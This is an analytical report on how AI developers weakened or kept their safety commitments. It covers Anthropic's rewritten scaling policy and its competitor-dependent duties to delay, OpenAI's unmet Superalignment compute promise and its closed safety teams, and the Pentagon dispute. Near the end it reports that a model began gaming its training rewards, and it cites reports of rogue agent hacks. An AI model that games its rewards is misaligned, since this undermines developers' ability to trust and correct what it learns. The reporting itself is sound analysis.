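Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two new kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company calls "ambitious, yet achievable". Anthropic does not regard these goals as hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal just because it is falling short.

By April 2026 Anthropic had reported meeting two of the goals by launching its ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping user data could improve its safeguards. Both goals were easy to meet, so meeting them is little evidence of whether the company will keep to a goal that delays a product. Anthropic replaced the security goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which will be a better test.

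The risk reports, due every three to six months, cover all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic has to estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. It may still release a dangerous model on the grounds that rivals' models are just as dangerous, but it then has to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

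The old exception also required Anthropic to admit that the risk was high, but the new procedure is more detailed and gives the trust a vote. Its weakness is that nobody outside the company has to check the report until Anthropic has an extremely capable model and has cut important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review before that point. In July the company reduced the number of employees who must see an unredacted report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200. The same update required it to disclose whenever it redacts something from the public version.

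### When Anthropic would still have to delay

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. The first applies only when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the second only when it already has one.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If competitors do have such models or soon will, and there is strong evidence that all of them can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In the third situation, Anthropic promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard where the cost is similar, but it never has to delay.

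Suppose Anthropic has just built a highly capable model, and its only serious competitors are two companies, B and C.

| Anthropic's competitors | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Neither B nor C will have such a model soon | Yes, until it can show the risk is contained or its lead ends |
| Both are close behind and both can show the risk is contained | Yes, until it matches their safeguards |
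| Both are close behind; B is careful and C is careless | No |
| Both are close behind; B is careful and C keeps its safeguards secret | No, unless Anthropic gets strong evidence that C is careful too |
| C is close behind and careless, but has one excellent, cheap safeguard | No, but it must try to copy the safeguard |

Whether Anthropic has a duty to delay therefore depends on the least careful company near the front. The more companies there are near the front, the less likely the duty is to apply, since any one of them could be careless or secretive. The race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled works similarly, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead only while the runner-up is far behind.

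Missing information also makes a delay less likely. Both duties require strong or clear evidence about rivals, and Anthropic warned that in many cases it would not have enough information to know whether a situation applied. A company that wanted to be cautious when in doubt would have promised to delay unless it had evidence that a careless rival was close.

In the July 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases where the appendix does not require a pause. Version 3.0 did not include that sentence. The company first addressed the point in April, after readers had asked for clarity, and said it was clarifying that it had always been free to pause. Because Anthropic promised only to consider pausing, nobody could show that it had broken the promise.

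### How the threshold moved

The two duties to delay also depend on what counts as highly capable, which Anthropic has adjusted twice since February. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That could mean a model that doubled researchers' productivity or one that doubled the pace of progress. In April Anthropic chose the second meaning, which sets a higher threshold because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

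By July Anthropic had a worked example. If more chips improve AI threefold in a year and better methods improve it another threefold, the total improvement is ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

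The July update also settled how the threshold applies if AI does much of the research while other sources of progress decline. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI keeps it at the usual pace, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because progress is no faster than before. The company wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and the definition is sensible for that purpose. But it also means that Anthropic could rely on AI for most of its research without triggering either duty to delay.

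### The company's reasons

Anthropic rewrote its promise mainly because it thought pausing alone while careless rivals carried on would be dangerous. It conceded in the new policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

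Anthropic also said that its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, though passing doesn't show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. The company used the stronger safeguards anyway, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade governments or other companies to act, especially when politicians were more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

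Anthropic's remaining reason was that one company could not meet the highest security standards alone. It quoted a report by the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that SL5, RAND's highest standard, was "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. But Williams and Freund identify SL4, one level lower, as the standard that moved from commitment to recommendation. The old policy required protection at roughly SL4, with a warning that more might be necessary, so RAND's conclusion applies to only part of what Anthropic gave up.

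Ambiguous thresholds and impossible standards would not justify dropping the pause on their own. Anthropic could have written clearer thresholds. And a promise to pause is meant for exactly the situation in which nobody can build a required safeguard yet, since a company whose safeguards are always ready in time never needs to stop. These problems are reasons not to pause only if waiting has a serious downside, and the downside Anthropic named was falling behind its rivals.

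### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's mixed verdict

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it mainly as correcting a design mistake. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and did not think political conditions had recently got worse. He thinks nobody knows enough about future AI to write binding promises that will still make sense when they apply. He would rather the company publish goals its staff can reach with effort.

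Karnofsky also thought the old promise was distorting the company's judgement. Williams and Freund explain that if declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would force Anthropic to stop, Anthropic had a strong reason not to declare it. Karnofsky said he had felt that pressure, though he did not believe it had led the company to make unreasonable decisions. The pressure was growing harder to resist because, as Anthropic had acknowledged two weeks before the rewrite, it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case and a level of security Anthropic already had, not a pause.

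This is a good argument against letting a company decide when its own penalty applies, but a weaker one for having no penalty, since Anthropic could have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky would probably answer that the evidence is too ambiguous for outsiders as well, and that few organisations have both the expertise and the independence to judge it.

Karnofsky thinks a company could be right to pause alone in some circumstances, but he doesn't expect any leading AI company to slow down significantly because of a policy like this one. If he is right, Anthropic would not have kept its promise to pause, so dropping it did little to reduce safety.

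Williams and Freund reached a similar view after a rather negative first reaction. They set out three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, but then it might lose its place among the leaders. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something else. They preferred the third option, partly because they already thought a real pause was unlikely.

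They still thought Anthropic had lost something valuable, because a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. They suggested that Anthropic could have made further promises that required little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a sufficiently powerful model.

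### The charge of broken trust

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gives the fullest account of the critics' case. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promises instead of breaking them quietly. But he argued that it had still broken promises that people had relied on, and that AI companies and governments would now find it harder to trust one another.

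Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic led people to believe. The company always reserved the right to revise its policy. But in a written exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it could not have read the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Nobody can check those conversations, but Hubinger's comment is on record and supports Habryka's account.

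Habryka does not think Anthropic should have kept the promise. He considers the old policy unworkable and says the company should never have published it. But he argues that Anthropic benefited from people's belief in the promise, which made working there easier to defend, and should now face the consequences of breaking it. Others recalled Anthropic employees' earlier assurance that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

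People outside the company also defended the change. The AI safety researcher known as davidad argued that voluntary slowdowns had been worth trying in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that this outcome was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed and said the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop.

Mowshowitz also objects that the new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic could lower its requirements only if a careless rival had reached the threshold or was about to. Now a company in the lead could become the careless competitor that releases everyone else from their conditional promises. Anthropic's duty to delay when it has a clear lead reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because the company can be first by a few weeks without having a clear lead.

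He had less faith in a company's promise to take a stand later than in a stand it took on an immediate question, as he thought Anthropic had done in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers also made their restraint depend on competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that would let it lower its safeguards in response to a rival. This came six months after Anthropic's exception for careless rivals and ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

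OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception in one way, because it applies only after a rival has developed or released a dangerous system. But its limits are less strict than they look. Once a rival's unprotected model is available to everyone, OpenAI could argue that almost any loosening of its own safeguards adds little to the overall risk. It would also need few safeguards to stay ahead of a rival that has hardly any. OpenAI did retain a promise to halt development of models that reach its highest risk category, "critical", until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

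Google DeepMind's condition is broader. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous while it lacked those safeguards. In February 2025 it added that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It described these as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Anthropic drew a similar distinction a year later, but it also listed situations in which it would still have to delay, which Google DeepMind had not done.

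In February 2025, Meta promised in the first version of its framework to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes listed there, if Meta could not reduce the risk. On a natural reading, a model does not uniquely enable an attack that people could already carry out with a rival's model. A competitor's release could therefore end Meta's duty to stop, even if Meta left the framework unchanged. Because this condition was there from the start, it is a limit on the original promise and not a case of erosion.

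Before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both weakened their own promises by adding conditions. They can't have been copying Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, although Anthropic's 2024 footnote had already given them an example to follow.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is an outside assessment of all four companies, graded by a panel of experts using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute is not neutral. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so its panel might be expected to be hard on companies that weaken promises to stop. Its rating of how well companies put their safety frameworks into practice can still miss the erosion of a pledge, because a company that makes its framework less demanding also makes it easier to follow.

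## What the closing of AI safety teams shows

Companies publish their safety policies but rarely say what resources they devote to safety. OpenAI made an exception in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, lasted ten months.

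### The Superalignment promise

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the work of OpenAI's safety team, all of whom said the team never received anything close to 20%. Its quarterly computing budgets were far below what the company had promised, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

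Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. The company then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development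 than on theories about future ones. Kahn quotes neither man denying the shortage of computing power, and OpenAI did not answer his questions.

That summer five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing power went to safety, according to their letter on the U.S. Senate website. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), so it did not have to give the percentage. It added that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company".

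The 2023 announcement partly supports that answer, because OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But it had promised the computing power for controlling superintelligent AI, and it described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. OpenAI changed what the promise meant without rewriting it, and if the 20% can cover any kind of safety work, the company can count work it would have done anyway.

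### What the 20% was worth

The promise was for a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has grown enormously since. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives its computing capacity, measured by electricity use, as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Nobody told the team how to spread the 20% over four years, one of Kahn's sources said. It could have meant 20% in every year or 5% in every year, or very little until the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 0.2 gigawatts when it made the promise, the two even schedules would have taken these shares of its total capacity:

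| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity every year (0.04 GW) | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity every year (0.01 GW) | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

These figures are rough. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, which would lower the 2.1% to about 1.3%. However, "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

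Keeping the promise would therefore have taken the largest share of OpenAI's computing capacity in the first year, when the team was asking for chips, and the share needed has since become small. The four years end in July 2027. Even if OpenAI had supplied nothing until the final year, it could deliver the whole amount on the more generous schedule (0.16 gigawatt-years) in that year with about 8% of its 2025 capacity. So OpenAI may still meet the literal terms of its promise. I would count the promise as broken anyway, because the company refused computing power to the team it had called its "chief basic research bet" and then closed the team.

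Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips got worse after the failed attempt to fire Altman, but another said the team had been short of chips from the start. If that source is right, OpenAI never kept its promise, so later pressure could not have eroded its compliance.

### Six teams

Most of the closed safety teams had no public promise of staff or computing power, though reports often describe the closure itself as a broken promise.

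| Team and date | Size | Promise attached | What happened to staff and work | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, March 2023 | About 7, down from about 30 in 2020 | General AI principles | Microsoft laid off the team; its Office of Responsible AI continued | It had added responsible-AI staff elsewhere |
| Meta, Responsible AI, November 2023 | Not published | No resources promised | Most staff moved to generative AI products, others to AI infrastructure | They would keep supporting responsible AI across the company |
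| OpenAI, Superalignment, May 2024 | About 25 at the end | 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, over four years | Staff moved to other research teams | Safety research would be part of wider research |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Not published | No resources promised | Staff and projects went to several teams | It supported the leader's decision to work outside the company |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, February 2026 | 7 | No resources promised | Staff moved to other teams | The leader would study AI's effects as "chief futurist" |
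| OpenAI, Preparedness, July 2026 (disputed) | Not published | The tests in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team | OpenAI says the team remains |

Only the Superalignment case involves a broken promise of resources. In the other cases, it matters more whether the work stopped or moved elsewhere. Microsoft came closest to stopping the work. It kept the office that writes its responsible AI rules but laid off the people who had helped product designers apply them.

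The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced that the team was closing when he resigned. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, its economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist and some of its projects went to the Mission Alignment team. NBC DFW reported that OpenAI said it fully supported Brundage's decision to do policy research elsewhere.

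Moving the staff did not always preserve the work. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, left OpenAI. She testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that she could have looked for another job there but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Some of the projects may have moved twice, because OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team about sixteen months later and transferred its seven members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That closure is probably weak evidence about safety research, because Data Phoenix describes the team's job as largely explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, though the team was also supposed to check that the company's operations were consistent with the mission.

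One reasonable argument for spreading safety researchers around a company is that people who work beside the engineers training a model can find problems while they are still easy to fix. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the case for dissolving Superalignment seriously but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A separate team has a budget and a leader who can defend it. But Superalignment had both and still didn't get its chips, and Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for them.

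The dispute over the Preparedness team matters more for OpenAI's current pledges, because the team assesses whether new models could cause a catastrophe. Stan (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research (*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). One executive would run both, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Preparedness team, in what Dent (2026) called a restructuring (*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputed the report, and Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI preparedness team*.

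OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework before releasing it in September. Some of that work may have been finished before the reorganisation, so the models OpenAI releases in 2027 will be a better test of whether the reorganisation has weakened the assessments.

OpenAI closed three safety teams in 21 months, contrary to the commenter's view that large organisations find it hard to get rid of a team once they have set it up. OpenAI's prominence in this list does not prove that it treats safety worse than its rivals do, because reporters watch it closely, its former staff talk to them, and a company that never sets up a named safety team cannot appear in the list.

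### Signs of a real decline

An organisation chart is a poor measure of safety work. Better measures are how many people do it, what share of the company's computing power they get, what they publish, and whether they can delay a release. Companies disclose very little of this, and nobody has consistent data over time for any large developer.

The best headcount figure is for OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported in August that many OpenAI researchers who worked on the risks of AGI had left, including John Schulman, a cofounder who had taken over alignment research after Leike left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, estimated that the number of such researchers at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. According to Obsolete, OpenAI grew from 770 employees to 1,700 between November 2023 and October 2024. If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, these researchers' share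 of the staff fell from about 4% to about 1%.

That is a steep fall, even allowing for an estimate by one former employee and dates that don't quite match. But the figures leave out people who work on the safety of existing products and cover only one year. They also measure OpenAI's loss rather than the industry's. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

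The only public figure for computing power is still OpenAI's 2023 promise, and the company has not said how much of that computing power has been used. Publications are easier to count, but a company can do safety research and keep it private, so a fall in publications could mean stricter review rather than less research. Brundage said OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he thought some limits were reasonable.

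The most important measure of whether safety staff can make a company keep its pledge is their power to delay a release. OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test GPT-4o before launching it in 2024, according to sources cited by Fortune (2024). Nine days is short, but the length of a test matters less than whether its results can stop a launch.

A possible example of such power comes from August 2026. Voss (2026) writes in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that OpenAI paused its largest training run after cybersecurity researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the framework's "Critical" rating. If true, this was an expensive act of restraint, and it counts against the idea that closing teams had left OpenAI's safety staff powerless. However, the account is brief and comes from a minor news site, so it needs better confirmation before it can be treated as strong evidence.

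OpenAI also still pays for some outside safety research. It gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers created by the UK AI Security Institute. The grant is large for a field where money is scarce but small for OpenAI, at less than 0.04% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue that Friar reports for 2025. Microsoft, too, said when it closed its ethics team that it had more people working on responsible AI than before. That could well be true, but the claim covered several kinds of work, so it doesn't show whether anyone was still doing the ethics team's particular job.

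### How far to trust the people who left

Most of what the public knows about these teams comes from people who resigned. Leike co-led the team that was short of chips, so he would have known what it asked for and what it got, and Kahn's other sources agreed with him. But the people who resigned are weaker witnesses to why executives refused, because they were mostly absent when the executives decided.

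They also had reasons to judge the refusals harshly, since researchers tend to believe that their own work deserves more computing power. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI", and other teams were presumably turned down as well. This would help answer a complaint that OpenAI treated Superalignment unfairly, but it does little to answer the complaint that OpenAI publicly promised a specific amount of compute and didn't provide it.

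Some sources had ties to OpenAI's competitors. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning. Lawyers for Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called Campbell to testify. Platformer's report on Mission Alignment discloses that its author's boyfriend works at Anthropic. These ties don't make their accounts false, and Campbell's could be tested in cross-examination. The published version of her testimony wrongly puts the end of Superalignment in late 2024, months after OpenAI had closed the team, though the error may be the reporter's.

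OpenAI's exit agreements distorted the record in the opposite direction. Until May 2024, departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company stood to lose their vested equity, which was often most of their pay. Signing also barred them from admitting that the clause existed. The practice went back to at least 2019, according to Obsolete, and became public because Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's equity. The company later told the senators that it would not enforce the agreements unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

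The silence of people who left before then is therefore not evidence that they were satisfied. Kokotajlo's criticism deserves extra weight because he was prepared to lose a great deal of money to be free to make it. Kahn's sources took less public risk by speaking anonymously, but several still feared for their jobs or equity.

Speaking out still carried some risk after those agreements ended. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the three in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", and that they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. The company may have had good grounds for firing them, even if they were right about safety. But the remaining researchers now have a reason to be careful about what they say.

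## Was competition the cause?

When a company drops a promise while its rivals are gaining ground, it can be hard to tell whether competition was the cause, because an election, a boardroom dispute or an impossible deadline may have come at the same time. Five explanations each fit some of the retreats, but they lead to different predictions about when companies will retreat, which will retreat first and which promises they will drop.

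| Explanation | When companies retreat | Who goes first | Which promises go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | After a rival gains ground or drops a similar promise | Companies that are falling behind | Those that cost the most sales or time |
| Political or legal pressure | After an election, investigation or threat | Companies most exposed to the officials involved | Those the officials dislike, even if they are cheap to keep |
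| Infeasible standards | As a deadline or danger threshold gets close | Whoever reaches it first, often the leader | Those that nobody could meet, with or without rivals |
| Changed beliefs about risk | After new evidence | Whoever finds the evidence most convincing | Those aimed at a danger that now looks smaller |
| Internal conflict or reorganisation | After a dispute or departure | The company with the dispute, alone | Those that the losing side championed |

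### Four retreats

The next table rates how well public evidence supports each explanation in four cases. "None" means that no evidence has become public, so the factor may still have played a part.

| | Banking alliance | BP's oil output target | Anthropic's pause commitment | OpenAI's Superalignment team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Some: Barclays left because others had | Strong: investors could compare BP with rivals that never promised to shrink | Strong, but Anthropic expected to lose ground and had not yet lost it | Some: other teams wanted the same chips |
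| Political or legal pressure | Strong: investigations, the Texas reviews and an election | None | Some: Anthropic cited an anti-regulatory climate | None |
| Infeasible standards | Some: the wider economy was cutting emissions slowly | Little: a company can always pump less oil | Some: the highest security standard is out of reach | None: OpenAI had the chips |
| Changed beliefs | None | Some: about demand for oil, not damage to the climate | Some: about the value of binding promises, not the danger | Some: OpenAI's leaders stressed testing over theory |
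| Internal conflict | None | None | None | Strong: Sutskever had voted to fire Altman |

The banks left roughly in order of their exposure to American politicians, US banks first and the large European ones months later. Competition for loans is a poor explanation. Sastry and colleagues found that members had not cut lending to polluting sectors any more than other banks had, so they had little business to win back by leaving.

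BP fits the competitive explanation better than the others. It was behind its rivals, its promise was expensive, and it retreated after investors lost patience. High oil prices would have given it a reason to pump more even without rivals, but those prices would not have made its managers look worse than ExxonMobil's.

If the team at OpenAI was short of chips from the start, as one of Kahn's sources said, the failed attempt to fire Altman can't fully explain the shortage. Competition probably made every chip more valuable to the product teams. But nobody who was there has said that the team was refused chips because of a particular rival, so this remains a guess.

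### Losing ground and expecting to

BP's managers could point to a share price that had already lagged, whereas Anthropic acted on a forecast of competitive pressure. It conceded that no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of their models crossing, within two years, thresholds that people understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

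Infeasibility is hard to treat as a separate cause, because competition helped make an already very hard standard impossible to meet. Karnofsky said the measures needed against the best-resourced states were incompatible in the near term with being "a high-velocity AI development company". A slower company might have met at least some of the standards that Anthropic gave up.

The timing also fits this reading. If competition were the only cause, a struggling company should have been the first to rewrite its pledge, but Anthropic was among the leaders. Its promise to pause had required little while its models were far from the thresholds, and it rewrote the promise when it could see that keeping it would soon be harder. Competition from rivals explains why it was unwilling to pause.

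A forecast is much harder to check than a share price, and companies may be comfortable believing that rivals forced their decisions, because this shifts the blame and justifies doing what is profitable. One commenter on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was astonished that so few critics had mentioned money, given how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain from a stock market listing.

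One way to test the claim is to ask whether the company supports rules that would bind both it and its rivals. A company that was using competition as an excuse would not want such rules, because they would take the excuse away. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to get stronger regulation than its own argument implied it should. It has done more since. Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, and he and Kaplan signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of four AI companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the signatories asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. This is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says about rivals, though a company risks little by asking for a law until one is about to pass.

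Companies' explanations are a poor guide to whether competition was the cause. Of the companies in the table, Anthropic blamed competition most openly, but it had not yet lost the competitive position it was worried about losing.

Karnofsky also rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". Since that is true of any prisoner's dilemma, his point seems to be that these companies would not want to pause even if everyone else did.

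In the two-firm testing game, each firm makes $40 million if both test and $30 million if neither does. Suppose one firm cares so much about being first that testing by both is worth only $25 million to it. It would turn down any agreement to test, whatever the other firm promised. If some AI companies are like this, competition still caused Anthropic's retreat, but no voluntary pledge could have prevented it. Karnofsky did not name the companies, so outsiders can't easily check.

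### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic published its rewritten policy on the same day that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company an ultimatum. The timing raises the suspicion that the government pushed Anthropic into weakening its safety promises.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the military could do with Claude. In January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI strategy that called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*. The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully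 autonomous weapons. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the dates up to April.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to allow all legal uses. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused. |
| 27 February | President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. |
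| 9 March | Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | A judge in California temporarily blocked the ban and the designation. |
| 27 August | The same judge ruled the designation unlawful. |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. |

The main evidence that the two events are linked is that they share a date. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) said it was not clear that they were related. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that they were not, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols*.

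Two other facts support the company's denial. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, starting well before the dispute became public. The rewrite also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for, because the pause commitment covered how Anthropic develops models, while the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use them. If Anthropic had meant the rewrite as a concession, it would hardly have refused the Pentagon's demand two days later.

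Politics still mattered more broadly, since Anthropic had cited the anti-regulatory climate. Its staff disagree about how recent that problem was. Karnofsky did not think it was new, while Hubinger wrote on LessWrong that the policy had always depended on turning into regulation and that this was "now extremely unlikely". On either account, the hope of a law had made it easier to promise a pause, and without that hope, the promise looked like a plan to pause alone.

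The dispute is better evidence that Anthropic held to its limits when doing so cost it business and rivals were ready to take its place. It stood to lose a $200 million contract. That same week, xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified systems, a position only Anthropic had held until then, according to Fortune (2026). The government also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the limits. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* (2026), Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.

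In one week Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, partly because rivals would not match it, but kept refusing to help the Pentagon with surveillance or autonomous weapons, even though rivals were not matching that either. If the Pentagon could get similar help from xAI, Anthropic's refusal would do little to stop either use, just as a lone pause might do little to stop dangerous AI. The company can reply that losing its place at the frontier might endanger the world, while losing a customer would not. But a pause also threatened Anthropic itself far more. Refusing the Pentagon put a contract and some other business at risk, while a pause of several years could have ended its chance of leading the field.

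The refusal did hurt Anthropic's business. The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar Anthropic's products from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. The California judge had seen the department's conduct as retaliation against a critic (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

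### When developers held back

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes several acts of restraint that the company took at different times and for different reasons. Around 1 September, news reports said that Anthropic had paused AI training, but the actual pause was narrower.

| What Anthropic did | When and for how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Threw out part of the training of Claude Mythos Preview | February; three days of training | The model had begun to game its rewards |
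| Froze changes to its training environments | April; about a month | Staff could not check new environments as fast as others built them |
| Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | From early April; most teams had met their goals by early summer | AI agents and new infrastructure were increasing its exposure faster than its defences |
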